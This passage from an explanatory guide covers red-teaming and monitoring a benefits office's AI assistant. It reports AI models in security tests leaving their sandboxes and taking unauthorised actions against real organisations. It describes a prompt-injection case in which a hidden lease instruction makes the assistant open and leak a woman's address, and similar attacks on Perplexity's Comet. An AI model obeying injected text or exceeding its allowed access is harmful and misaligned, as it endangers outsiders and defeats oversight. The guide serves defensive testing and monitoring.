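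| Not tested | Leases that arrive on paper; instructions spread over several months |

The assistant opened the woman's file in 31 runs, which is as important as the six letters. In the other 25 runs, only the model's choice of words kept her address out of the letter, and the office should not rely on that for protection. The right repair is to restrict the assistant's access to the file, because it could still have opened the file if the provider had only trained the model to write more careful letters.

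The last row matters because a reader may assume that a threat missing from the report was tested and caused no problems. OWASP treats gaps in coverage as findings and wants testers to report which threats they did not test.

### Severity

An attack with a 3% success rate can still deserve a high rating, and OWASP warns against dismissing rare outcomes with a high impact. If only ten applicants a year tried this attack, each with a 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one leak in the year would be about one in four. A leak could lead to a woman's death, and nobody can take back an address once somebody has read it. By contrast, an attack that made the assistant address letters to "Dr" instead of "Mr" in 40% of runs would be a minor finding.

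No agreed scale exists for these ratings. Allahbakhsh and colleagues note that existing scoring systems for software flaws were not designed to follow an attack through a model's behaviour to its effect on people. Among the factors they would count are:

- what the attacker needs and how reliably the attack works
- how much the assistant may do without asking anyone
- whether somebody can reverse the result
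- whether another control would catch the failure.

OWASP also considers whether the attack persists between sessions and whether it affects a single document or a shared source, so a false rule in the rulebook ranks above a false note in one file.

The office should agree on the scale before testing, and should measure harm to the people affected as well as cost to itself. The leak in the sample finding might cost the city little money, so a rating based on financial loss could be "medium", and the repair could wait for the next release.

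### Repair and retest

The search tool's refusals are the most useful evidence in the retest. On its own, finding no leaks in 200 runs would still be consistent with a leak rate as high as about 1.5%. But the provider has replaced the model's judgement with an ordinary check on the claim number, and the testers can verify this check directly by trying one unlinked file after another. The assistant still tried to open the wrong file in 28 runs, so the model is about as easy to mislead as before, and the office should record that only the tool now protects the woman.

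Repairs can also harm honest applicants. If the assistant could read only the applicant's own file, it could not handle joint claims by couples, so the repair allows it to read files linked to the current claim. But if a couple separates and the office leaves the link in place, the attack works again. The testers should therefore also retest with a separated couple, and the office needs a procedure for removing links promptly.

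A retest is valid only for the system that the testers attacked, and AI systems change often:

- **A new model version** may treat the same lease differently, for better or worse. Computer Weekly reports that the UK AI Security Institute's testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a method that gets around a model's safety rules in general), and several hours a few model generations later. A result from an old model therefore says little about a new one. Newer models are often harder to attack, but nobody can assume this of a particular update, especially if the provider has switched to a cheaper model.
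- **New standing instructions** can undo a defence by accident. Somebody might add "mention other household members where relevant" to make letters friendlier, and so give the assistant a reason to include other people's details.
- **A new tool** can bypass a repaired one. If the provider adds a function that looks up relatives, the limits on the search tool may not apply to it.
- **New documents, permissions or filters** change what an attacker can reach and what the model reads.

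A full two-week test after each change would be too expensive. Instead, the office can keep the documents that worked as attacks, along with the honest but awkward ones, and have software resubmit them all before every update goes live. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend checks like these for changes to models, prompts, documents and permissions. Submitting 40 documents 25 times each would take 1,000 runs. The set will miss attacks nobody has thought of, so OWASP advises reviewing the selection as methods develop. The office should bring the testers back for a new tool, a change of model, or any change that allows the assistant to do more without a caseworker.

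This only works if the office knows about the changes. If the provider updates the model without notice, the latest test report can become obsolete, so the contract should require notice and time to rerun the tests.

### Published assessments of two real systems

Most test reports stay private because they describe weaknesses. Public accounts tend to be summaries written by the system's owner or by the testers it paid, so they probably favour tests that ended well.

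The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) tested GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions about government services. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports two public pilots over 18 months, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions on subjects from tax to benefits and visas. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how subject experts checked the answers against a quality framework, while GDS attacked the system together with the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence and the AI Security Institute. Staff also reviewed conversation logs and failures to decide what to improve.

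daily.dev's *GOV.UK chatbot gets smarter but slower as LLMs improve*, a summary of a report in The Register, gives the results. The assistant resisted 508 adversarial attempts, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 76% to 90% between the pilots. If the 508 attempts were comparable and independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, and the count alone doesn't show how varied or persistent the attackers were. For somebody asking about benefits, the larger risk is probably an ordinary wrong answer, since about one in ten was still inaccurate. The result also can't be transferred to the benefits office's assistant, which opens case files and sends letters.

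The other system is Comet, Perplexity's web browser, whose AI assistant can read pages and act in the user's accounts. Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test it before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the testers wrote a threat model and then used it to choose their attacks. They demonstrated four prompt injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail account through the assistant. The firm attributes the flaws to the system's failure to treat outside content as untrusted, and it gives five recommendations for other developers. The attacks would also have exposed emails from people who had never used Comet.

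Comet still had problems after the test. A month after the launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams*, the browser company Brave showed that a command hidden in a Reddit post could take over a user's Perplexity account. The user only had to ask Comet to summarise the page. Comet had again treated text from a web page as though it came from the user. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, mentions that the company is building a similar assistant. Brave therefore had a commercial interest in finding fault with Comet, but its demonstration is still evidence of a flaw.

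Perplexity had paid for a competent test and, according to Trail of Bits, addressed the findings, yet within weeks outsiders found another way to exploit the same kind of weakness. The benefits office should therefore keep some of its testing budget for the first months after launch and give outsiders an address for reporting what the testers missed.

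## Keeping a test from harming outsiders

The testers attacked a copy of the assistant that held only invented applicants. On the live system, the same 200 runs would have opened a real woman's file 31 times and leaked her address in six letters.

A test can also hurt people without leaking anything. If the letter tool is connected to the real post, it could send a refusal to someone whose claim is sound, and she may give up her flat before anybody corrects the mistake. Heavy testing can also slow the live service. The 1,000 runs that the office repeats before each update amount to more than three days of ordinary work. Firms that run language models usually cap how many requests a customer can make in a minute, so real applications could wait behind invented ones. If the system under test can reach the internet, it may get into the computers of an organisation unconnected with the office,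 as happened several times in 2026.

### Written permission and scope

A cloud host may have to give permission, as well as the office, the provider and the firm that runs the language model. The provider probably rents its servers from a host, whose other customers may be on the same machines. Large hosts usually publish rules on what customers may test without asking, and these rules commonly forbid flooding a service with traffic.

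Testers who attack a system without its owner's permission may be breaking the law. A test can also harm applicants. If nobody has warned the firm that runs the model, it may mistake the test for a real attack and suspend the account. If the live assistant uses the same account, the office can't process its 300 applications that day. The test therefore needs its own account. Each written permission should give the dates, the testing firm, the systems covered and a contact at the organisation that signed it.

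The scope should list what the testers may attack and put everything else off limits, because nobody can name every forbidden computer that the assistant might reach. It is still worth naming forbidden systems that testers could easily mistake for the office's own, such as those of the contractor that prints its letters.

The scope should also limit what testers do once an attack works. A tester who manages to open a real applicant's file should close it, note the file number and report the flaw. One file is enough to prove the flaw exists, and copying more would only expose more people.

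### Tests that reached real organisations

Before releasing a model, AI companies measure how well it can break into computers, because criminals may want to use it for that. In these tests, the model has to find a piece of information hidden in an invented company's network. The companies switch off some of the model's safeguards, so they rely on the test network being isolated. The security firm Irregular ran such tests for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. In tests for all four, the network had an internet connection that should have been closed.

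Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. In one exercise, the invented target also had the same name as a real website.

The tests reached three organisations. One organisation's passwords were exposed, along with a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, a harmful software package was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 outside computers, including one at a security company, whose login details leaked as a result. The third organisation had a web application compromised.

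None of them alerted Anthropic. The company began searching its records only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that models had escaped from one of its own tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had noticed nothing. In a letter to the company, the Office of Representative Casar pointed out that the earliest of these incidents, from April, had gone undetected for roughly three months. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in runs that its first search had missed. It says it has now notified everyone affected.

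Meta confirmed a similar breach on 5 August. According to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026), Meta attributed it to a misconfiguration by Irregular, which had told Meta about it. Meta did not name the company affected, and promised a full account once it had the facts. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how Meta authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

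Google's tests reached three companies in May. According to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*, Irregular informed Google at the end of July, and Google decided it did not need to tell the public because the model had stopped. Google confirmed the incidents in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, says in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* that the company made sure the three organisations knew, and that it worked with the tester on changes to its processes. Google also says the organisations suffered no harm.

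Telling the three companies was more urgent than telling the public, because only the companies could secure their systems. But public disclosure helps other organisations find their own failures. Anthropic might not have searched its records in July if OpenAI had not made its disclosure public.

The companies' accounts differ on the cause. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single exercise, in which the firm's check on the invented company's name missed a little-known real domain. Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different exercises, and only one involved a shared name. A better name check would therefore have prevented one of them, while closing the connection should have prevented all three. Anthropic has since concluded that its models' behaviour was also at fault, but still believes the incidents would not have happened on a properly isolated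 network.

Irregular says it has added safeguards and plans to recheck invented names before each run, improve its monitoring of logs, and agree on every exercise's set-up with the customer in writing. The Record quotes a critic who objects that the firm gave no dates, no named person responsible for each fix, and no criteria for outsiders to verify the improvements. A deployer can ask for all of these when it hires a testing firm.

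The benefits assistant is much less likely to break into another organisation, because it can only search case notes and send letters. But its testers may use more capable AI models to look for flaws, and those models need the same restrictions.

### Sealing the copy and inventing the applicants

Irregular's customers believed the connection was closed, and nobody checked. Anthropic now asks outside testers who work with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default, allow only the connection to the model itself, and verify this before every test (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It also wants them to use a monitor that ends the run and alerts a person if the model goes beyond the agreed scope.

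The benefits office can do its own check in a few minutes by using the copy to try to open an outside website, send an email and print a letter. All three should fail. The letter tool should instead save its output in a folder for the testers to read. An update or restart may restore the original settings, so the office should repeat the check every morning of the test.

The network has to enforce these limits. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software firm Black Duck argues that a model's own judgement cannot contain it, and recommends blocking outgoing connections by default and logging every attempt. Written instructions are still useful as a second layer. Anthropic recommends wording them as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). A false claim makes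 real systems look like part of the exercise. People can make the same mistake. A tester told that every file in the copy is invented may not realise that a doctor's letter copied across by accident is real.

An invented applicant's name may also belong to a real person in the city, and a made-up mobile number may belong to a stranger. The office can reduce this risk by using streets that don't exist, as the testers did, and phone numbers and email addresses that it owns. It should search its real files for each name before the test, and again before it reuses the set a year later. As with training examples, inventing the cases is safer than removing names from real files.

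Each test account should belong to one named tester and stop working on the day the test ends. Researchers got into McHire through an old test account that had been idle since 2019.

### Stopping the test

One named person at the office should be able to stop the test at any time without asking a manager. She needs a deputy for when she is away, a phone number that the testers will answer, and a way to switch off the test accounts and the letter tool herself. The office and the testers should agree beforehand on what will make them stop:

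- a real person's data appears in the test
- the system under test contacts a computer outside the scope
- the live service slows down beyond an agreed limit
- somebody outside the test reports a problem.

UK AISI had to use this kind of authority in July. It had given models from OpenAI and Anthropic internet access during a cybersecurity exercise to make the conditions more realistic. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. In 10 of 122 runs, a model had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute declared an incident and contained it within about an hour of discovering it. However, the exercise had started on 25 July, according to OpenAI (2026), so the quick response did not prevent the actions models took before anyone noticed.

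The institute's instructions listed the networks that the models were allowed to attack and several that they were not, but did not cover the open internet. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the institute named this omission as a possible cause.

Somebody should therefore watch outgoing connections during a test, because a weekly review of the logs could leave an outsider exposed for days. This is harder when the test consists of attacks. Irregular says that existing monitoring tools flag most of a model's permitted attacks as suspicious, and that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Monitoring is much easier on a sealed copy of the benefits assistant, because any connection other than the one to the model is a reason to stop the test.

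### A contact for outsiders

People outside the test also need a way to report problems. In case a test letter reaches a stranger, the copy's letter template should say in large type that the letter is a test and give a phone number. The person who answers must know that a test is under way and be able to reach whoever can stop it. A general switchboard might tell the caller to ignore the letter.

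The office should also have contact details for every organisation whose systems a mistake could affect, such as the printing contractor and the cloud host. Anthropic notified two of the three organisations on a Monday and was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on the Thursday. Outsiders may never notice that something has gone wrong, and the two organisations Anthropic reached had not. The testers therefore still have to look for harm themselves, with a complaints number as a backup.

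### When to test the live system

A test copy always differs somewhat from the live system. It may lack a former employee's forgotten login, or have tidier case notes and stricter permissions, and its caseworkers know that the applicants are invented. Because of these differences, the copy can pass every test while a flaw in the live system harms real applicants.

Connections with other organisations are especially easy to miss. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) describes a test in which its team attacked a federal organisation's real network. The team took over much of the network, found that it had trusted connections to several partner organisations, and used one to enter a partner's systems. A test on a copy of only the organisation's own servers would probably have missed these connections. Permission also matters, because a tester who follows such a connection is attacking another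 organisation.

Irregular similarly argues that some exercises need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a sealed exercise may understate what they could do. That is reasonable for a firm that measures how dangerous a model is, but the benefits office wants to know whether an applicant can obtain someone else's address, and it can learn most of that without an open internet connection.

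The office can fill many of the remaining gaps with small live checks.

| What the copy may miss | A limited live check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real permissions | Two testers, each with an invented applicant's account, try to open each other's files | The search returns a real person's file |
| Old accounts | Staff review the list of live accounts without attacking them | Somebody disables an account that a caseworker needs |
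| Connections to partners | Testers identify the connection and stop there | A scan disturbs the partner's system |
| Caseworkers under normal pressure | A few invented applications go into the ordinary queue | Real applications wait longer |
| Printing and post | One test letter goes to an address that the office controls | The contractor sends it to the wrong address |

A live check is justified when testers can't answer the question using the copy and any likely harm would be small and reversible. Disclosing an address is irreversible, unlike a ten-minute delay, so the testers should never aim the lease attack at a real applicant's file, even if she is unlikely to find out. They should also never put a false rule in the live rulebook, because it would affect real applicants the same day.

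Refusing all live testing would also put applicants at risk. If the search tool has the right limits on the copy but not on the live system, the woman's address remains exposed and a dishonest applicant could find it. The office should first fix the problems the testers find on the copy, then check the live system with invented applicants. At the rate seen in the first test on the copy, 20 uploads would lead the assistant to open about three files, so the invented target needs a name that no real applicant shares.

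The testers should schedule these checks for a quiet hour, when somebody at the office is watching and can stop the checks. They should list every document, account and application they add to the live system, and remove them all afterwards. An invented lease left in the store could mislead the assistant months later, while it handles a real claim.

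## Monitoring whether the system still works for the people it affects

The benefits assistant can start to fail applicants even if nobody attacks it. An employer may switch to a payslip layout that the assistant misreads, the city may raise its income limit and forget to update the rulebook, or the provider may install a new model that treats students' letters differently. A test before launch can't reveal these faults because they don't exist yet. The office therefore has to keep measuring the live system and pay special attention to the applicants least likely to report a problem.

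### What NIST found about monitoring

The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines post-deployment monitoring broadly. Monitoring begins once a system is in at least partial working use, so a pilot with real applicants counts. It includes any kind of measurement, such as tracking, evaluation or data collection, and need not be continuous. It covers the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, but not wider matters such as the effect of AI on employment in the city.

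NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. The first had 33 experts from federal agencies, the second 26 outside experts, and the third 157 participants, including model developers, deployers and academics. Rao and colleagues put the number of outside experts at about 200. Two reviewers worked from notes rather than recordings to sort the participants' remarks into themes, along with passages from 87 papers. The themes show what specialists find difficult, but they don't measure how many deployers monitor their systems or how well.

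The report divides monitoring into six categories. The examples here come from the benefits office.

| Category | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of refusals that a second caseworker would overturn |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Hours in which uploads fail |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How often caseworkers reject a recommendation, and how long they spend on it |
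| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Attempts to open unlinked files, which need their own logs and alerts |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and standards | Whether every applicant is told about the AI |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether fewer eligible people apply |

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, which suggests that researchers have neglected them. Participants also described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. They often did not know what to measure, which baseline (normal value) to compare it with, or how large a change should prompt action. Ground truth, the correct answers needed to check outputs, was often late, expensive or unavailable. Participants also had difficulty detecting drift, and complained about costs and a shortage of qualified staff.

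A deployer therefore can't just buy an approved method, but ordinary statistics and industrial quality control can supply much of what the benefits office needs.

### How monitoring differs from testing and audit

In a test before release, testers choose the inputs and usually know the right answers. Monitoring covers whatever real applicants send in, and the office often doesn't know the right answer when it makes the decision. A fault found in live use can then become a case in the next test.

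Workshop participants also asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and Rao and colleagues leave the question open. In practice, the office's own staff could monitor the system every week, and an independent auditor could check once a year whether their figures are right and whether anybody acted on them. The office needs the outside check because an organisation that measures itself may choose flattering figures. Participants mentioned Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target. For example, if managers reward a low number of successful appeals, staff may discourage applicants from appealing.

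### Two kinds of drift

Input drift is a change in what the system receives, while performance drift is a change in how well its outputs fit reality. Either can happen without the other. For example, more applicants may start sending earnings statements from delivery apps, which the assistant may read correctly. Or the city may raise the income limit while applicants and their documents stay the same, so that recommendations based on the old limit become wrong.

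Measuring input drift requires no ground truth. The office can record the share of applications in each category during a normal period and compare it with the current share. A common summary is the population stability index:

PSI = sum over all categories of (current share − earlier share) × ln(current share ÷ earlier share)

Suppose payslips fall from 60% to 50% of proofs of income, bank statements stay at 30%, and delivery-app statements rise from 10% to 20%. These changes contribute about 0.018, 0 and 0.069 to the population stability index, which totals about 0.09. Analysts often treat anything below 0.1 as stable, yet the share of delivery-app statements has doubled. The office should therefore check each category as well as the total.

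Text is harder to sort into categories, but the office can still track its language and length, and how often the software fails to extract it. The office can also track the assistant's outputs, such as the share of refusals, and how often caseworkers overrule the assistant. Resubmitting the invented test applications every week, not only before each update, may also reveal unannounced changes to the system. This check can't reveal a change in the applicants, because the invented applications stay the same.

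None of these figures shows whether a decision was right. The refusal rate may rise because more ineligible people have applied, or stay at 20% while wrong refusals replace correct ones. To measure performance drift, somebody has to establish the right decision in a sample of real cases and compare the error rate with an earlier one. The benefits office often learns the right decision from an appeal months later, and may never learn it if an eligible person accepts the refusal.

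### Epic's sepsis model and the dispute over ground truth

Ground truth can also depend on who defines it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the American company Epic Systems released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the Epic Sepsis Model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC, which measures how well its scores separate patients with sepsis from those without, was 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that the model missed two-thirds of patients with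 sepsis and often gave false alarms, though Epic disputed the study.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis and wasn't wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers thought too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. Both figures could therefore be correct, but a doctor needs to know how well the model predicts the illness. The benefits office would make a similar mistake if it counted a recommendation as correct whenever a caseworker approved it, because the assistant would look perfect if the caseworker approved everything.

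Results from other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 in outside studies of the original model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* calculates an average of 0.65 over 922,754 cases. A hospital could not have used the developer's figure or another hospital's to learn how the model performed on its own patients.

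Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic based it on a clinical definition of sepsis and had it trained on each hospital's own data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it in live use at four American health systems, immediately after each switched it on. Across 227,091 hospital visits, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it did better than the original at every site.

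The sites still needed very different settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At the University of Michigan, the lower setting would have flagged roughly 6,100 visits, about 800 of which involved sepsis, and missed about 540 other visits with sepsis. These figures exclude patients who met the definition of sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the developer advises against using scores from that period. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the published accuracy leaves out many of the people the model was meant to help.

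A system can also influence the records used to check it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and blood cultures, and those orders are part of how the study identified sepsis. The model would then look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues think the effect was probably small, because the rate of sepsis did not rise after the change and the hospitals already used alerts from the old model. They note that there is no standard solution to this problem. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

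In August 2025, more than four years after the Michigan study reported poor results for the original version of the model, over 100 healthcare organisations were still using it. A deployer should decide in advance which results would lead it to replace a system and who can authorise the replacement.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its Smart Check model carefully before launch, but the results changed when it went live. The model scored welfare applications to decide which ones the city should investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit someone's home, and an investigation may delay much-needed payments. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and excluded gender, nationality and age from the data.

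Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the first version wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. The city reweighted the training examples until the two rates were almost equal. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, says that the system is out of use but still lists fairer treatment and greater accuracy among its advantages.

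In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model and monitored whether it treated groups equally and chose cases better than caseworkers did. The model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding those that needed investigation. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants, which reversed the original bias. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

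A plausible explanation for the extra investigations is that more than half of the training cases had been labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold too low and could easily have raised it, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

Chance may account for part of the reversal. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The true rates may have been higher, which would make chance a less likely explanation. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months of testing. The city could not yet be sure of the pattern, which was a reason to continue, but real applicants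 would have borne the harm of further testing.

Which group the model seemed to treat unfairly also depended on the measure. In tests of the first version, it wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch. Lighthouse Reports points out that when groups differ in how often their applications really need investigation, reducing the gap on one measure widens it on others. Amsterdam chose to compare the share of each whole group that it would investigate without cause, because it wanted to spread that harm evenly. The benefits office should likewise choose its measure by considering what a mistake does to the applicant.

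Before the pilot, the city had taken the unusual step of measuring its own caseworkers' bias, and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. During the pilot, the model replaced the caseworkers' initial selection, so the city also lost the ability to compare the two on the same applications. It could have kept a comparison by having caseworkers assess a random sample without seeing the model's score.

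Lighthouse Reports found that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city had not checked. Monitoring by group can only reveal problems in the groups that are measured. When the city dropped Smart Check, it returned to the caseworkers whose bias it had already documented. An organisation that switches off a faulty system still has to monitor whatever replaces it.

Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that people can only really identify discrimination after it has occurred. If so, the size and length of a pilot matter because they limit how many people a hidden bias can harm.

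### Why an alarm can miss a small group

The benefits office decides about as many applications in a week as Amsterdam's pilot covered. Suppose it makes 1,500 decisions a week and normally refuses 20%. The weekly figure will vary by chance even if nothing changes. Its standard deviation, a measure of that variation, is:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.2 × 0.8/1,500) ≈ 1.03 percentage points

Here p is the normal refusal rate and n is the number of decisions. People in quality control commonly set an alarm three standard deviations from the normal value, at what is called a control limit. The office's upper limit is therefore about 23.1%, which the rate would exceed by chance alone about once in 14 years.

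If one applicant in 25 is self-employed, the office decides 60 such cases a week. The standard deviation of this group's weekly refusal rate is about 5.2 points, so its alarm sounds only above 35.5%. The office would have to refuse 22 of the 60, instead of the usual 12, to set it off.

Now suppose a fault raises the refusal rate for self-employed applicants to 30%. Six more people a week lose money they are entitled to, but the overall refusal rate rises only from 20% to 20.4%, far below the general limit. The alarm for self-employed applicants would sound in only about one week in six. Because the office's figures would look normal in most weeks, the fault could easily last for months.

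These calculations assume that the group's normal refusal rate is also 20% and that decisions are independent. If self-employed people are normally refused 25% of the time, they need their own baseline. Decisions are not fully independent, because a single bad rule can affect many people at once.

### Longer windows and running totals

Adding several weeks together makes chance variation smaller and lets the office set a tighter limit.

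| Self-employed applicants | Decisions | Alarm sounds above |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 60 | 35.5% |
| Four weeks | 240 | 27.7% |
| Thirteen weeks | 780 | 24.3% |

If the true rate had risen to 30%, one four-week check would have about a 78% chance of detecting it, compared with about 50% for four separate weekly checks combined. However, 24 people would already have been wrongly refused by the end of the four weeks. The office should keep the weekly alarm to catch sudden failures and add longer windows to catch smaller changes.

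It can also keep a running total. Each week, it takes the number of refusals in the group, subtracts 15 (halfway between the normal 12 and the worrying 18), and adds the result to the total, which is never allowed to fall below zero. In normal weeks the total stays near zero, but if the group's refusal rate rises to 30%, the total grows by about three a week. An alarm set at nine would typically sound after about a month.

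The office could instead lower the weekly limit to two standard deviations, or 30.3% for this group. If it monitored 20 groups of this size, it would get about one false alarm every two weeks. That is reasonable when checking a false alarm takes a caseworker a morning and missing a real problem leaves applicants without money for rent.

All of this depends on knowing who belongs to each group. The office will have employment status on file, but it may not record disability or first language. Collecting that information would help it find unfair treatment but would also create more sensitive data to protect, a conflict between monitoring and privacy that Rao and colleagues describe. The office could ask applicants to provide the information voluntarily, keep it away from the assistant and the caseworkers, and give only the totals to the people who monitor the system. These totals would miss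 anyone who chose not to answer.

### Sampled human review

A second caseworker can provide ground truth by deciding a sample of cases again. She should see the original documents but not the assistant's recommendation or her colleague's decision, so that neither influences her. If the two caseworkers disagree, a senior colleague settles the case and records why.

The office refuses 300 applications a week. If 5% of the refusals are wrong, that is 15 people. A random sample of 30 refusals has about a 21% chance of containing no wrong refusals. The chance that four weekly samples all miss them is about 0.2%. At half an hour each, 30 reviews would take 15 hours a week.

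A random sample is much less useful for finding a fault that affects a small group. In the self-employed example, only six of about 306 refusals that week would be wrong, so a sample of 30 would contain fewer than one of them on average. But if the reviewer looked at ten of the 18 refusals in that group, she would almost certainly find at least one wrong one. Each week, the office could take 20 refusals at random and ten from a different small group, choosing a group next if its alarm sounds or somebody complains. When it estimates the overall error rate, it has to correct for having sampled small groups more heavily.

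The organisation should also review a sample of grants. A person who receives money by mistake is unlikely to complain, and she may have to repay it after she has spent it.

### Appeals and complaints as data

An upheld appeal is one of the few ways the office learns for certain that a decision was wrong. If a fifth of the 15 people wrongly refused each week appeal, the office will hear from three of them. The other 12 may not know that they can appeal, or may not have the time or the language skills. Rao and colleagues note that people may not report a problem if doing so is too burdensome. One workshop participant warned that only unhappy people respond to automated surveys.

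Complaints are useful for finding faults, but they do not reliably show how common those faults are. Appeals may fall because decisions have improved, or because a new letter has made it harder to find out how to appeal. Comparing appeal rates between groups can also be misleading, because the people the system treats worst may be the least able to object.

The office can still learn a lot from a single complaint if it records the reason for refusal, the type of document, and the version of the assistant. Suppose a self-employed applicant appeals against a refusal based on the planted rule about audited accounts. The office should correct her case and search for every other refusal made for the same reason. If the false rule has been in the rulebook for a month, the office may find dozens of people who never complained.

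The office should also look for people who don't appear in its complaints. Welfare advisers may see several clients with the same problem before the office does, so somebody should speak to the advisers every month. The office could also telephone 20 people a month who were refused or who abandoned their applications, and ask whether they understood the decision and what they did next. Both methods would still miss harm too small for any one person to mention, such as an extra two days' wait for thousands of applicants. The office can only find such a delay by measuring waiting times itself.

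Participants in NIST's workshops also said that organisations were often unclear about what to do once monitoring had found something unusual. For every alarm, the office should name a person who must investigate it and specify what that person may do immediately. If the alarm for self-employed applicants sounds, for example, she could send all refusals in that group to a second caseworker until somebody finds the cause. At 18 refusals a week, the second reviews would take about nine hours a week.

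## Monitoring for attacks

The lease attack would not change any of the office's weekly figures, such as the refusal rate or the number of appeals, because it produces just one letter containing a stranger's address. To deal with attacks, the office has to be able to find individual cases and reconstruct what happened in them.

### What the log has to contain

Suppose the former partner reports that the man has turned up at her new home. Resubmitting his lease would not show whether the assistant gave him the address, since the assistant disclosed it in only 6 of 200 runs with the testers' leases. The office needs records made when the lease was first submitted.

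| Record | What it shows after the lease attack | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The uploaded document, the text the model received from it, and the sender | The hidden instruction and the account it came from | The office has the file; the provider has the extracted text |
| Retrieved text | Whether the woman's file reached the model | The provider; the office has the editing history of its notes |
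| Versions of the model, standing instructions and filters | Whether the trouble began with an update | The provider, or only the model's developer if it changed the model without notice |
| Output | The recommendation and the full text of the letter | The provider; the office has the letters it sent |
| Tool calls, including refused ones | The search for the woman's name | The provider |
| The caseworker's decision | Who approved it, what she saw and how long she took | The office |

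The extracted text matters because the lease may look harmless on screen. The record of tool calls should come from the tools themselves, because a misled model may report that it worked as usual.

The office has the records of how an incident began and ended, and the provider has most of the records of what happened in between. Rao and colleagues found that this is a general problem, because developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information. Workshop participants also struggled with logs scattered across many machines. The office's contract should therefore give it a copy of the provider's records, or at least a right to get them within a day. Every entry should carry the same case number, and the office's and provider's clocks should agree. If the provider's clock runs ten minutes fast, the search for the woman's file may appear to come after the letter it led to.

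### The European draft standard

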